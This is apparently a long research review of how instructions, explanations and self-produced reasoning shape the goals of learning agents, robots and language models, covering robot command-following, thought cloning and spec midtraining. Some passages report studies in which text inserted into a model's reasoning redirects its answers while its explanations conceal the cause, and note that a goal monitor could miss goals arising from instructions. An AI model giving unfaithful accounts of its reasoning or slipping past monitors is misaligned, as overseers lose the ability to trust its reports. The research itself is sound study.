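The two-feature model gives no reason to expect much resistance to a contrary reward. The agent that prefers shape has weights of 2c for colour and 3c for shape. If the reward now favours colour whenever the two conflict, training on these conflicts adds 2k to the colour weight and subtracts 3k from the shape weight, where k grows with the amount of training. The object with the unique colour then scores 13k − 5c, so the agent switches to colour once k exceeds about 0.38c. Reversing the preference takes less than half as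 much change in the weights as creating it did. A real agent might keep its preference longer, especially if it kept predicting words about shape, but testing this would need a separate experiment.

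## Agents and robots that receive instructions

The agents in the odd-one-out rooms learned from explanations they had to predict, but gained nothing from explanations they only received as input. An instruction is also an input, but in instruction-conditioned training it helps determine which actions earn a reward. If "lift a pencil" and "lift a helicopter" are equally common in the same room, an agent that ignores the words will be wrong half the time.

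A learner of this kind has a policy written as

π(action | scene, instruction),

which gives the probability of each action for a particular scene and instruction. Some agents learn it from rewards, but robots more often learn by imitation, from demonstrations that each come with an instruction, and training makes the demonstrated actions more probable. Both methods check whether the learner acted correctly, but neither checks whether it used the instruction to decide what to do.

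### Two kitchens and two commands

Suppose a robot learns from demonstrations in two kitchens, each with a bowl, a drawer and a stove. In the white kitchen the command is always "put the bowl in the drawer", and in the blue kitchen it is always "put the bowl on the stove". The robot could learn to obey the command, or to put the bowl in the drawer whenever it is in the white kitchen and on the stove whenever it is in the blue one. Both rules fit every demonstration. Swapping the commands between the kitchens would be a conflict test.

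Information theory can measure how much a learner loses by ignoring the command. Let v be the scene, l the instruction and a the action. The entropy H(l | v) is the average uncertainty about the instruction, in bits, for someone who can see the scene. If the training loss is the average of −log₂ p, where p is the probability the policy gives to the demonstrated action, then the lowest possible loss is H(a | v) without the instruction and H(a | v, l) with it. The difference satisfies

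H(a | v) − H(a | v, l) = H(l | v) − H(l | v, a) ≤ H(l | v).

The two differences are equal because both measure the information that actions and instructions share once the scene is known. The inequality holds because entropy can't be negative. *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify* (2025) and *APT* (2026) both use this bound to explain why robots ignore instructions. In the two kitchens, H(l | v) is zero, so a robot that ignores every command can fit the demonstrations perfectly.

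Now suppose that some demonstrations in each kitchen come with the other command.

| Share of demonstrations with the less common command | Lowest extra loss from ignoring commands | Success in training if the robot always does the usual task |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 bits | 100% |
| 5% | 0.29 bits | 95% |
| 20% | 0.72 bits | 80% |
| 50% | 1 bit | 50% |

It matters where these demonstrations take place. If the trainers keep the first two kitchens unchanged and add a third in which both commands are equally common, a robot that ignores all commands will do badly there. But a robot that obeys commands in the third kitchen and chooses by room in the other two will still fit all the demonstrations. A robot trained this way might also obey commands in the white kitchen, but the demonstrations don't require it to.

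The bound also doesn't show that a robot will ignore the command. *LangForce* (Lian, Yu and colleagues, 2026) claims that this lack of information theoretically prevents a model from learning to depend on the instruction. That claim is too strong, because a robot that always obeys also fits the demonstrations perfectly. For a robot to learn to rely on the scene instead, something else must favour that solution. *APT* suggests that a rule that ignores the instruction is simpler, so training tends towards it when the part of the network that produces actions starts from random values. The preference for easily extracted features in the wordless mazes makes this plausible, but experiments are needed to establish how far it happens in practice.

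### Early agents in a room with two objects

The bound poses little difficulty when the scene does not determine the task. In *Environmental Drivers of Systematicity and Generalisation in a Situated Agent*, Hill, Lampinen and colleagues (2019) trained agents in a simulated room with two objects, using instructions such as "find a toothbrush" and "lift a pencil". Choosing the wrong object ended the episode without a reward. An agent learned to find every object in a set but practised lifting only some of them. When told to lift the others, it did so almost perfectly. In a similar test, the agent had to put objects on a bed or a tray, and it succeeded more than 90% of the time with objects it had only lifted before.

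Negated instructions were harder. In a room with a box and one other object, "find a not box" means the agent should go to the other object. Agents that had learned negated instructions for only six objects got 40% right when the negated word was new, which is worse than guessing, because they tended to go to the object they should have avoided. Hill and colleagues suspect that these agents had learned "not box" as a name for the other objects in the training set. Both that meaning and the ordinary one fit the training episodes, so the instruction was ambiguous. Accuracy rose to 60% with 40 training objects and to 78% with 100.

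Hill and colleagues also tested whether the agents needed language to generalise in this way. They built a small grid with four objects of one type, such as red squares, and four of another. One type was correct in each episode. The agent received a reward of 1 for each correct object it collected, and collecting a wrong one ended the episode. Some agents were given the name of the correct type. The others received no words and had to guess, but a reward for the first object showed them that they had guessed correctly. Both groups trained on half of the combinations of colour and shape and were tested on the other half.

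To compare agents with and without language fairly, Hill and colleagues counted only episodes in which the first choice was correct. The agents without language did somewhat worse at first, in both training and testing, but the gap became negligible with more training. Both groups did much better than chance on new combinations. The researchers call this analysis inconclusive, but it suggests that agents can learn to treat colour and shape separately without language, and that the instruction in this task mainly saved them from having to guess.

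The agent's view of the room made a clearer difference. Agents that saw a whole grid from above succeeded in putting new objects on a bed 40% of the time. Agents whose view moved with them and showed only their surroundings succeeded 60% of the time, close to the 63% in the three-dimensional room.

### Turning words into rewards

Rewarding an agent for following instructions requires a way to determine when it has followed them. For "build an L-like shape from red blocks", a programmer would have to write code that accepts the L in every position and orientation and ignores the blue blocks. *Learning to Understand Goal Specifications by Modelling Reward* (Bahdanau, Hill and colleagues, 2018) replaces this code with a second network. Its method, AGILE, trains a reward model D(c, s) to estimate the probability that situation s satisfies instruction c. The positive examples are instructions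 paired with pictures of the finished result, and the negative examples are situations the agent reaches while trying to follow an instruction. The agent earns a reward of 1 whenever D is above 0.5.

An agent that builds the same thing regardless of the instruction earns little reward, because its results become negative examples for the instructions they don't satisfy. But as the agent improves, more of its results satisfy the instruction, and the reward model is still trained to reject them. Bahdanau and colleagues therefore rank the agent's results by the reward model's score and remove the highest-scoring ones from the negative examples. Removing the top 75% worked best.

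In a grid world with 990 possible instructions about the positions of blocks, agents trained this way succeeded 99.5% of the time, compared with 99.9% for the best agents trained on a hand-written reward. The method needed more than 100,000 examples to perform at its best, and reached 60% with 8,000.

The examples also clarified ambiguous instructions. A block in the top right corner is in one sense above a block in the bottom left, but Bahdanau and colleagues used "above" to mean immediately above, and the reward model had to learn this from the pictures. But if every picture of an L had shown it in a corner, the model could have learned to reward only Ls in corners, since the instruction would not have ruled this out.

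Other researchers keep the ordinary reward and add a bonus for behaviour that matches an instruction, a method called language reward shaping. Huang, Lipovetzky and Cohn (2023), in *A Reminder of its Brittleness*, tested it in *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game in which rewards are rare. They gave agents a higher learning score for winning more often and starting to win sooner. Their strongest agent without a language reward, which also earned a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations, scored 0.55 and solved its room in every run. When they added a learned language reward, the score fell to 0.07 and only 16.7% of runs succeeded.

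To find out why, they wrote an idealised bonus that compared the agent's path with the instructions directly. The score was 0.61 when the bonus rewarded only complete matches in the right order. It fell to 0.18 when the bonus also rewarded partial matches, and to 0.05 when the order no longer mattered. In the last case, agents kept pursuing the reward for the final instruction, which was to walk to the door, without first fetching the key. These agents had a badly written reward, like the agent that held its claw in front of the camera.

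Language rewards still helped in some of Huang and colleagues' experiments. The idealised bonus helped a weaker agent that otherwise never solved the rooms, and in an easier room the learned bonus sped up learning even for the strong agent. But instructions can exclude good solutions. In one room, the ordinary agent jumped off a cliff and survived, while the others followed the instructions down a ladder.

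### Robots that lose their commands

The robots in recent experiments start with far more knowledge of language than these agents did. A vision-language-action model is first trained on images and text, then learns from demonstrations to turn camera images and a command into movements. Researchers often test such models on LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks divided into four suites of ten, called Spatial, Object, Goal and Long. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out that LIBERO's test tasks are the same as its training tasks, except for tiny changes in the objects' starting positions. A high score is therefore weak evidence that a robot uses the command.

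Lian and colleagues trained a model on LIBERO without commands. In the Spatial, Object and Long suites, where each scene goes with one task, it succeeded 90.2%, 99.6% and 86.0% of the time, compared with 97.8%, 98.8% and 92.0% for a model that had commands. In the Goal suite, where all the tasks share the same scene, the model with commands succeeded 97.4% of the time and the model without them 9.8%, about what a robot would score by picking one of the ten tasks at random. The same pattern holds for the kitchens in the example.

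Those models never had commands. *When Vision Overrides Language* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) took models trained with commands and tested them without any.

| Model | Average success with commands | Average success without | Success without commands on the Goal suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 69.1% | 10.0% |
| π0 | 94.2% | 18.5% | 3.4% |
| π0.5 | 96.9% | 51.7% | 10.2% |

(π0 and π0.5 are particular models, not the policy π above.) OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5 could often infer the task from the scene. π0's low score is harder to interpret. The model may depend more on the command's meaning, or an empty command may simply be an unfamiliar input that disrupts its movements.

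Rewording a command is also a poor test of whether a robot understands it, because a robot that pays little attention to commands can still do well. In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) rewrote commands in longer or less direct language, and the success rate of OpenVLA-OFT fell only from 97.1% to 81.5%. When they changed the command to name a different object in the same scene, success dropped almost to zero. The robot usually carried out the original task, which suggests that it was paying little attention to the command. Zhou and colleagues likewise found that a robot trained to put salad dressing in a basket made nearly the same movements when the command was "xxx".

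### Robots that receive a different command

*Encoded but Not in Control* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports a conflict test of four recent models, in which the command named another object in a familiar scene. Two of the models, FastWAM and LingBot-VA, also learn to predict what the camera will show next. The named object was always visible, within reach, and present in the training data.

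| Model | Success with the original command | Success with the new command | Completed the original task despite the new command |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 98.2% | 11.5% | 69.5% |
| GR00T N1.7 | 98.5% | 0.5% | 90.9% |
| FastWAM | 100.0% | 0.0% | 95.0% |
| LingBot-VA | 99.6% | 1.3% | 84.4% |

These results come from the Object suite. On real robots, π0.5 completed the newly named task in 5.8% of trials and the original task in 74.2%. GR00T N1.7 completed them in 3.3% and 90.8% of trials, respectively.

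The robots usually completed a task, so they had not lost their skill, but they could have lacked the particular skill that the new command required. Zhou and colleagues found that small changes in an object's position could make the same kinds of model fail, so a robot may know how to grasp a bottle only where it has grasped one before. Fang and colleagues separated the two explanations by removing the object that the robot had learned to pick up in each scene while keeping the new commands the same. Across three models, the gripper touched the object named in the command 64.4% of the time, up from 39.0%, and success doubled from 20.0% to 40.0%. The old object had been distracting the robots from tasks they could do. Since they still failed 60% of the time without it, a lack of skill must explain some of the failures too.

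The robots were still somewhat sensitive to words. When Jiang and colleagues replaced the command with an unrelated sentence, π0.5's success rate on the original tasks fell from 98.2% to 64.9% in the Object suite and from 98.0% to 11.7% in the Goal suite. Words can thus disrupt a robot's behaviour without determining which object it pursues. An experimenter who measured only whether changing the words affects success could wrongly conclude that the robot was following instructions.

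### Changing the command halfway through

Even in a scene that fits several tasks, the robot's movements soon show which one it is doing. *Escaping the instruction black hole of vision-language-action policies via optimal-transport wormholes* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used two tasks with the same layout, in which a robot had to fetch one of two identical bowls, from the stove or from a cabinet. When the researchers changed the command at the start, the policies π0 and π0.5 followed the new one in all 80 trials. They followed it in only 2 of 80 when the change came 15 steps later, although the gripper would not close on the bowl for another 20 to 40 steps.

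Li and colleagues explain this with a version of the two-kitchen argument. In the demonstrations, whenever the arm is already moving towards the stove, the command is to fetch the bowl from the stove. If we change any policy so that in such situations it acts as if it had received this usual command, whatever the actual one is, its predictions on every demonstration stay the same, and so does its loss. Adding demonstrations of the same kind doesn't help, because the command never changes while the arm is moving.

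The argument also predicts when a robot should still respond to a new command, and another of their experiments supports this. A robot's movement towards a bowl shows which object it is going to pick up, but not where it will put it. When a new command named a different object, π0.5 followed it in 12 of 48 trials after 20 steps and in 1 of 48 after 60 steps. When the new command kept the object and changed only the destination, the robot followed it in all 48 trials for changes up to step 40, and in 14 of 16 trials at step 60. It stopped following such changes at step 80, once it was carrying the bowl towards the old destination. Momentum or a general loss of attention to language would not explain this difference between object and destination changes.

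### Remedies for ignored commands

One approach is to strengthen the effect of the words while the robot acts. Fang and colleagues ask two models for a movement, one that receives the command and one that sees only the scene. They then combine the movements as

a = a(scene) + ω × [a(scene, command) − a(scene)],

where ω controls how much the command counts. Suppose the scene alone leads the robot 10 centimetres to the left, and the new command reduces this to 8. With ω = 2 the robot moves 6 centimetres to the left, and with ω = 6 it moves 2 centimetres to the right. If the command made no difference to the original movement, no value of ω would help.

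Lian and colleagues change the training instead. They add a term to the usual loss that rewards an action a if it lets a model infer the instruction l better than it could from the scene v alone, as measured by log p(l | a, v) − log p(l | v). In the original two kitchens this difference is zero because the scene already identifies the command, so the method can only help when the scenes in the training data leave the command uncertain.

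Li and colleagues' method does not require the robot to respond to the command. If the robot fetches the stove's bowl because its arm is near the stove, moving the arm near the cabinet should make it fetch the cabinet's bowl instead. Their program uses recordings of successful runs to find a suitable arm position for the new task, moves the arm there and returns control to the unchanged model.

| Remedy | Test | Success before | Success after |
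|---|---|---|---|
| Strengthening the command (Fang and colleagues, π0.5) | New tasks in familiar scenes | 13.2% | 21.7% |
| Rewarding informative actions (Lian and colleagues) | Four tasks in unfamiliar simulated scenes | 55.2% | 66.5% |
| Moving the arm (Li and colleagues, π0.5) | Command changed partway through | 1.2% | 93.1% |
| Training on changes of command (Li and colleagues, π0.5) | Command changed partway through | 1.2% | 92.1% |

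The rows contain different measurements, so the table doesn't show which remedy works best. In Lian and colleagues' test, for example, the command doesn't conflict with a trained habit. With Fang and colleagues' method, π0.5 still completed the old task in 36.2% of trials, down from 60.9%.

The last row is the most direct test of the information argument. Li and colleagues trained a model on examples in which the command changes partway through a task, so the arm's position no longer identifies the command. The model then followed most changes without any help. The data were only part of the cause, because the researchers had also altered the network to let the command reach the actions only through a single token. Ordinary imitation on the same data did significantly worse.

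Returning the arm to its starting position and beginning again was also effective, giving π0.5 a 90.0% success rate. This simple method is a strong baseline for more elaborate ones, although it makes the robot's movements much less smooth.

### Whether the new goal is inside the network

A robot that ignores a command may still carry information about it internally. Jiang and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 at the positions where the network processes the command. The classifiers identified the object named in the new command almost perfectly, even though the robots usually went for the old one.

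This is less surprising than it sounds, because the command names the object and activity at those positions would almost have to reflect it. The result does show that the network doesn't lose the word early on, but it doesn't establish that the network represents a goal. Jiang and colleagues did not alter the activity to see whether the robot's behavior would change, and they say their evidence does not establish causation.

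Li and colleagues measured how much of the change in movement required by a new command the robot makes. If the command requires the planned movement to shift by 10 centimetres and it shifts by 1.3 centimetres in that direction, the ratio is 0.13. In one trial, the ratio was 0.13 at a point when the command still received 92% of its initial attention from the part of π0.5 that produces actions. Attention to words is therefore a poor measure of whether they control behaviour.

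*Natural language instructions induce compositional generalization in networks of neurons* (Riveland and Pouget, 2024) gives a clearer case in which an internal state controls the task. Its networks receive simulated sensory signals and must respond in the right direction, or hold back, according to a written instruction. The tasks include responding to the stronger of two signals and responding to the weaker one. A language model with fixed weights reads the instruction, and a trained layer turns its output into an embedding of 64 numbers, which goes into the network that produces the response.

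The researchers trained networks on 45 of 50 tasks and tested them on the other five, giving them only an instruction for each. The best networks scored 83% on average. Networks that received an arbitrary code for each task, with no words, scored 39%, and networks that received a code that described how the tasks were related scored 88%. In one test, the researchers showed the signals for one new task along with the instruction for another. Scores fell the most for the networks with the best language models, which suggests they relied on the instruction's meaning.

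Inside the successful networks, going from "stronger" to "weaker" changed the activity in about the same direction whether the signals were, for example, sights or sounds. The network could then handle a combination it had never practised. Across networks and tasks, a measure of this regularity correlated with performance on new tasks (r = 0.61), but that correlation alone doesn't show that the regularity causes the performance.

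Two further experiments changed the internal state directly. In one, Riveland and Pouget built the embedding for a task by arithmetic, taking "weaker" minus "stronger" for one kind of signal and adding "stronger" for the other. Networks trained with language performed far better on these embeddings than networks trained with arbitrary codes. In the other, they withheld the instruction, froze all the weights and used feedback about errors to adjust only the embedding's 64 numbers until the network performed the task. Changing this state changes what the network does, so it meets the second half of the definition of a goal representation. However, the tasks are brief and closer to "sort by shape" than to a goal that an agent pursues through a maze.

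The meaning of these numbers was specific to each network. When one network put the adjusted state into words for a second network to follow, the second scored 93% on tasks it had practised. It scored only 31% when the researchers copied the numbers directly into it. Words worked better because both networks had learned to interpret them.

Examples can also tell a system what to do, but they may produce a different internal state than an instruction does. In *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) extracted patterns of activity called function vectors from language models doing a task, using prompts that either described the task or only gave examples of it. Adding either kind of vector to a model's activity made it better at the task when the prompt contained neither a description nor examples, so both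 had a causal effect. But the two kinds came from partly different components of the model. Someone who monitors a model for a goal by looking for the state that examples produce could therefore miss the same goal when it comes from an instruction.

### What the robot does when nobody gives a command

Hill and colleagues' agents could look for a pencil in one episode and a helicopter in the next, and Riveland and Pouget's networks performed 50 tasks with one set of weights. In both cases, training taught the learner to turn instructions into goals, and each instruction then selected the goal. Such a goal is easy to correct because a new instruction replaces it, but it gives no evidence that the earlier words left a lasting preference.

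When Fang and colleagues gave π0.5 an empty command, its grasps over 50 trials still centred on the object it had learned to pick up in that scene. The robot therefore had a goal even without a command. But language probably did little to create that goal, because Lian and colleagues' model acquired much the same habits from demonstrations without any commands.

The robots that carried on with the old task after a change of command seem to have done so largely because of where the arm was, rather than because they had retained the old instruction. With the same weights and the same new command, the model moved the arm toward the old bowl from one position and toward the new bowl from another, so moving the arm was enough to end the old goal's influence. Three-year-olds also go on sorting by colour after the rule has changed, but most of the preschoolers who returned a month later to the second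 card game still sorted by the first rule, without any such cue from an unfinished movement.

None of these studies tested whether a robot that hears one instruction more often than others comes to prefer that goal when given no instruction. To test this, researchers could train a robot on demonstrations of fetching red and blue bowls from the same table, most of them paired with the command "fetch the red bowl", and then let it choose a bowl without a command. A second robot, trained on the same demonstrations without words, would show how much of any preference for red came from the movements alone.

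## Agents trained to produce their own words while acting

Researchers have built agents that produce their own words to name a goal or to plan as they act. Some of these designs draw on Vygotsky's theory that children guide their actions by talking to themselves. An agent's words might determine what it pursues. They might also help it remember something or give its network more steps in which to compute, and either could improve its performance without changing its goal.

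### New goals from old sentences

*Language as a Cognitive Tool to Imagine Goals in Curiosity-Driven Exploration* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020) borrows Vygotsky's idea that children use speech to come up with new plans and goals, and proposes agents that do the same. Its agent, IMAGINE, is a simulated hand in a flat world with three objects at a time. It can move around and grasp things. It can also make animals grow by giving them food or water, and plants by giving them water. It receives no commands or outside rewards. A program acting as a parent puts the objects needed for the agent's chosen goal in the scene, and afterwards describes what the agent achieved.

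The agent learns in a loop:

1. The program describes an outcome, such as "grow red lion", and the agent stores the sentence as a possible goal.
2. The agent trains a reward function, a network that judges whether a sentence is true of a scene.
3. It looks for stored sentences that differ by one word. "Grasp red lion" and "grow red lion" suggest that "grasp" and "grow" are interchangeable, so it turns "grasp green tree" into "grow green tree".
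4. It practises the new goal, and its own reward function scores the attempts.

The program never describes a growing plant. An agent that has not yet practised goals about growing plants responds to them by bringing food and water equally often, as it would for an animal. Once it starts practising them, its reward function rewards only water, presumably because the plant doesn't grow otherwise, and the agent gradually brings water more often.

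Agents that made up their own goals succeeded 76% of the time on goals that the program never described, compared with 51% for agents that did not. When Colas and colleagues had agents use random strings of words as goals, the agents explored more but did not become reliably better at the goals the program never described. Policies that processed the whole scene at once, instead of object by object, succeeded only about 15% of the time and did not improve when agents made up goals.

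In IMAGINE, words clearly supply the goal, since the policy receives the sentence and the reward function scores the result against it. But the agent may not need to compose the sentence itself, because agents did about as well when given a perfect list of the unfamiliar goals in place of their made-up ones. Recombining words seems useful because it is an easy way to find goals worth practising, even though fewer than half of the agent's sentences described something achievable (it tried to grow furniture, for example). The agent picks among its goals at random, so its words don't help it choose between them.

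### Copying thoughts as well as actions

In *Thought Cloning* (2023), Hu and Clune trained agents to produce a sentence at every step. The agents move through a grid of nine rooms, see only a small area in front of them, and receive a written mission, such as fetching an object. A hand-written program can complete these missions, and Hu and Clune translated its internal states into "thoughts" such as "open red door to explore". They generated a million demonstrations that paired each action with the thought behind it.

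One part of the agent learns to produce the thought, and another learns to choose an action based on it. Training reduces

loss = −2 log p(thought) − log p(action, given the thought),

where each p is the probability the agent gives to the demonstrated thought or action. The part that acts at first receives the program's thoughts, and then increasingly the agent's own. In an earlier version that used only the program's thoughts in training, agents got stuck during tests, switching between wrong plans, because they had never practised recovering from one. Meichenbaum and Goodman's programme for impulsive children had a similar handover, from an adult's directions to the child's.

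Agents trained this way learned faster than agents that copied only the actions, and performed better at the end of training. They also outperformed agents with nearly the same network that passed unlabelled numbers, instead of words, from the first part to the second. A larger network or an extra stage of processing alone therefore can't explain the advantage.

Hu and Clune then tested the agents on levels with longer solutions or more complicated missions. The training levels took about 84 steps on average, and the longest test levels took more than 425. The agents with thoughts did better at every level of difficulty, and their advantage grew as the levels became less like those in training. When Hu and Clune gave these agents the program's thoughts during the test, they performed almost perfectly even on the hardest levels. So the agents' actions depended on the words, and they failed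 mostly because they chose the wrong words.

The thoughts mainly set smaller goals, since the mission already states the final one. In one run, a purple ball blocked the way to a purple box. The agent produced a plan to remove the ball, removed it, and went on to the box. Thoughts may also help the agent remember, because the part that produces them receives earlier thoughts.

This comparison has a gap because the agents that produced thoughts had learned from the program's plans, which the other agents never received. Replacing each sentence with an arbitrary code would show whether it matters that the plans are in words. Having agents predict the thoughts without using them to act would show whether the benefit comes from learning the plans or from following them.

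The yellow-star experiment for children who talk to themselves would also work with these agents. Researchers could remove the mission, train some agents to produce "go to the yellow thing" and others "go to the star", and run the conflict test with and without their thoughts.

### Mumbling and working memory

In December 2025, Jeffrey Queißer and Jun Tani of the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology (OIST) published a study of self-directed speech in neural networks. SciTechDaily's *Letting AI Talk to Itself Made It Much Smarter* (2026) describes the study. The researchers' network has a language layer, three stacked layers for movement and several working-memory slots that each briefly hold a piece of information. Its tasks include reproducing a pattern and reversing it, and a language input at the start identifies the task.

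According to OIST's *AI learns better when it talks to itself*, networks with several memory slots generalised better on these tasks. The researchers then trained networks to "mumble" to themselves a set number of times. These networks did better than networks trained without mumbling, especially when handling several tasks or many steps.

This speech seems closer to counting aloud than to setting a goal. A figure caption from the study, reproduced in Cohen's *AI systems learn better when trained with inner speech like humans*, describes the mumbling as introducing the network to counting. Counting can help a network keep its place in a long pattern, but the language at the start has already set its task. To test whether mumbling helps only by adding steps, researchers could have a second set of networks mumble just as often, but in a way that carries no information about the count.

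*A computational model of language functions in flexible goal-directed behaviour* simulates the role of inner speech in a card-sorting test where people have to work out the current rule from feedback. Removing language's contribution to storage made no significant difference, and the researchers conclude that inner speech mainly helps people focus on the rule that has been working. But they built the separate functions of language into the model, so the result is weak evidence about what inner speech does in people.

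### Applying a strategy to a feature missing from the examples

*Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* tested the language model Chinchilla on a written version of the odd-one-out task with the magic wand. Chinchilla had learned only to predict the next word. Its prompt contained four worked episodes in which experiments identified the feature that mattered. That feature was always one of the same two, such as colour or shape, in the worked episodes, but was a third feature in the test episode.

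The examples were ambiguous between "choose by colour or shape" and "choose by whichever feature the experiments identify". The model applied the strategy to the third feature when the examples included explanations and step-by-step reasoning. Without them, it had some success with the two familiar features but could not extend the strategy to the new one.

The explanations may have led the model to the more general strategy. But during the test it also wrote its own explanations and reasoning, which could have helped by recording what it had found or giving it more computation. To separate these effects, the researchers could have kept the explanations in the examples and stopped the model from writing any during the test.

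Another experiment in the same work avoids this problem. The researchers repeated Lampinen and colleagues' conflict test with small agents that learned by copying an expert instead of from rewards. These agents also based their choices on whichever feature they had learned to name in explanations, so the effect doesn't depend on an agent's own trial and error. The words can't have served as notes or extra computation, because the policy again didn't receive them.

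### Controls for memory and computation

The agents in *Inner Speech as Behavior Guides* (2026) turn what they observe into inner speech and choose an action based on both the observation and the speech. Since the speech comes from the observation, it can't add information about the scene. It can still make the agent settle on one goal, preserve information for later, or give the network more time to compute.

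Wang (2026), in *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought*, points out that experiments on written reasoning often change the text, the model's internal states and the amount of computation at once. In one study Wang describes, meaningless filler preserved much of the benefit of written reasoning on some tasks. A stricter test would keep the amount of computation fixed and change only what the text says.

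The following changes would help to tell the three roles apart:

| Change | If the words set the goal | If they store a fact | If they only add computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the words with filler of the same length | The agent may pursue another goal | It does worse if it needs the fact | It does about as well |
| Name a different goal in the words | It pursues the new goal | It keeps its goal | It keeps its goal |
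| Keep the fact visible throughout | The words still matter | The words stop mattering | The words still help |

Words can have more than one role, so a real agent may fit several columns.

### Changing what a model has written

Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, asked language models for lists such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. They inserted a sentence against including an obvious choice, such as Einstein, into the model's private reasoning. The stated reason was either hostile ("I hate human") or fairly plausible.

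| Model | Included the obvious choice normally | After a hostile reason | After a plausible reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.7% | 26.4% | 43.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 99.8% | 8.1% | 7.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 99.6% | 7.8% | 13.9% |

This fits the second row of the table of controls, because the words named a new aim and the models usually followed it. But a sentence such as "I must avoid Einstein" is close to an instruction, so the experiment shows that text in this position can redirect a model, but not that a model's ordinary reasoning determines its choices. The models' explanations of their answers were also poor. When the researchers asked DeepSeek-R1 why it had left something out, its answer gave the hostile reason only 5.1% of the time.

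*Computation, Not Memory* (2026) swapped reasoning that models had written themselves between pairs of logs that differed in whether a file was locked. With the reasoning it had written for the same log, Qwen3-8B moved the unlocked file in 45 of 114 pairs and never moved the locked one. When given the reasoning it had written for the unlocked version, it moved the locked file in 43 pairs. The reasoning therefore almost completely determined the action, even though the log still showed that the file was locked.

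The model used the text for more than remembering something it could no longer see. But the swap probably changed the model's beliefs about the lock rather than its goal. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) similarly found that editing an agent's reasoning strongly changed which actions it preferred, while editing an internal state linked to its decisiveness had much less effect.

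The words an agent writes can also control its actions without improving them. In *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?*, Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied a driving model that writes its reasoning before choosing a direction. When they randomly reversed the directions in that reasoning, the model's F1 score, which penalizes both missed and mistaken choices, fell from 72.1% to 16.8%. Yet a version that wrote no reasoning scored 73.5%. Reasoning raised the score of a less trained model from 63.7% to 68.9%.

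Lin and colleagues also replaced the reasoning with padding of the same length. The average log-probability of the correct direction fell by 1.81, making that direction about six times less probable. In a separate path-planning task, the log-probability of the correct path fell by only 0.09. The content of the reasoning therefore mattered much more for choosing a direction than for planning a path, although the padding may also have disrupted the model because it was unfamiliar.

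### Decisions made before the words

A model may also settle on an action first and then write reasoning that fits it. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, trained a simple classifier to predict from a model's internal activity whether it would use a tool. The classifier sometimes worked before the model had written any reasoning. Changing the activity reversed the decision in 7% to 79% of cases, depending on the model and the test. The reasoning then often justified the new decision.

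This evidence is stronger than prediction alone, which is easy to misread. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) examined internal activity just before a model mentioned a possible answer in its reasoning. In two families of models, the activity predicted that mention much better than it predicted the final answer, although in another setting it mainly predicted the final answer. A classifier can therefore detect what a model is about to write without detecting a decision.

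Other models seem to decide late. In *Why2Speak* (2026), classifiers predicted a model's decision only slightly better three quarters of the way through its reasoning than from the text it had been given. Their AUROC (where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect) then rose from at most 0.68 to 0.98 at the end. Some of that rise may come from the model copying a conclusion it had just written. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026), researchers had some success predicting the answer of a model trained to reason, but little success changing that answer by altering the model's internal activity.

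These findings are compatible with the ones from edited text, because an early internal preference can shape what a model writes, and the written conclusion can then determine what the model does. Wang concludes that internal states should be the default explanation, but allows that text can matter more in tasks that require explicit intermediate steps.

### After the words stop

In most of these tests, the words are present when the model chooses, so the results provide little evidence about lasting goals. IMAGINE provides some evidence of persistence. When its simulated parent gave descriptions only in the first tenth of training, agents that invented goals still did better on unfamiliar goals than agents that received descriptions throughout but invented none. The early descriptions gave them enough material to keep setting new goals.

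Lin and colleagues' driving model also benefited from words it did not use when choosing. When they trained it to choose first and explain afterwards, it scored 74.5%, a little better than the version without reasoning. They think that learning to explain improved the model's internal representations. To explain why learning such text helps robots, Chen and colleagues suggest that it may give them easier tasks to master before the full task of turning images into actions. Both explanations concern task performance, and neither experiment tested whether the words changed which goal the system would choose when goals conflicted.

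## Language models that read reasons before seeing examples

Unlike an agent that can look back at its own written plan while it acts, a language model can't look back at the documents it read in midtraining. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li and colleagues start from a *model spec*, in which a developer describes how a model should behave and why. They generate a large set of documents that discuss the spec and train the model on them in midtraining, to prepare it for the examples of the behaviour that it sees next, during supervised fine-tuning.

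The hope is that a model that already knows which principle the examples illustrate will be more likely to learn that one.

### Two reasons for liking cream cheese

In the simplest experiment, the examples were chats in which an assistant expressed preferences about cheese, such as liking cream cheese more than Brie. An assistant might have these preferences because it values affordable things or American things, or because it just likes those cheeses. Li and colleagues wrote one spec that explained the preferences by affordability and another that explained them by pro-American values. They trained one copy of Llama 3.1-8B, a small language model, on documents about the first spec and another copy on documents about the second. They then trained both copies on the same cheese chats.

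The two models also differed on subjects unrelated to cheese. The one that had read about affordability preferred cheaper items in art, transport and fashion. The one that had read about American values took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. As with the ship dispatchers, the difference must come from the documents, but the tests measured each value separately. A stricter test would put the two values in conflict by making both models choose between, say, an expensive American car and a cheap foreign one.

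Other models that read the documents and then had only general training in following instructions, without the cheese chats, showed the values less strongly. Li and colleagues think this is because documents teach a model the principles and the reasons for them, while examples teach it to act on them.

A small calculation, not taken from Li and colleagues, suggests another reason why the documents and the cheese chats might work better together. Suppose a model treats its training as evidence about what kind of assistant it should imitate. It starts with probabilities of 5% for an assistant that values affordability, 5% for one that values American things, and 90% for one with neither value. An assistant with either value would certainly have the cheese preferences, while one with neither would have them by chance one time in ten. Documents about affordability raise the probability of that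 value to 30% and lower the probability of neither value to 65%. To find the effect of the cheese chats, we multiply each probability by the chance that such an assistant would have those preferences, then rescale the results to add up to 100%.

| Training | Values affordability | Values American things | Has neither value |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 5% | 90% |
| Cheese chats only | 26% | 26% | 47% |
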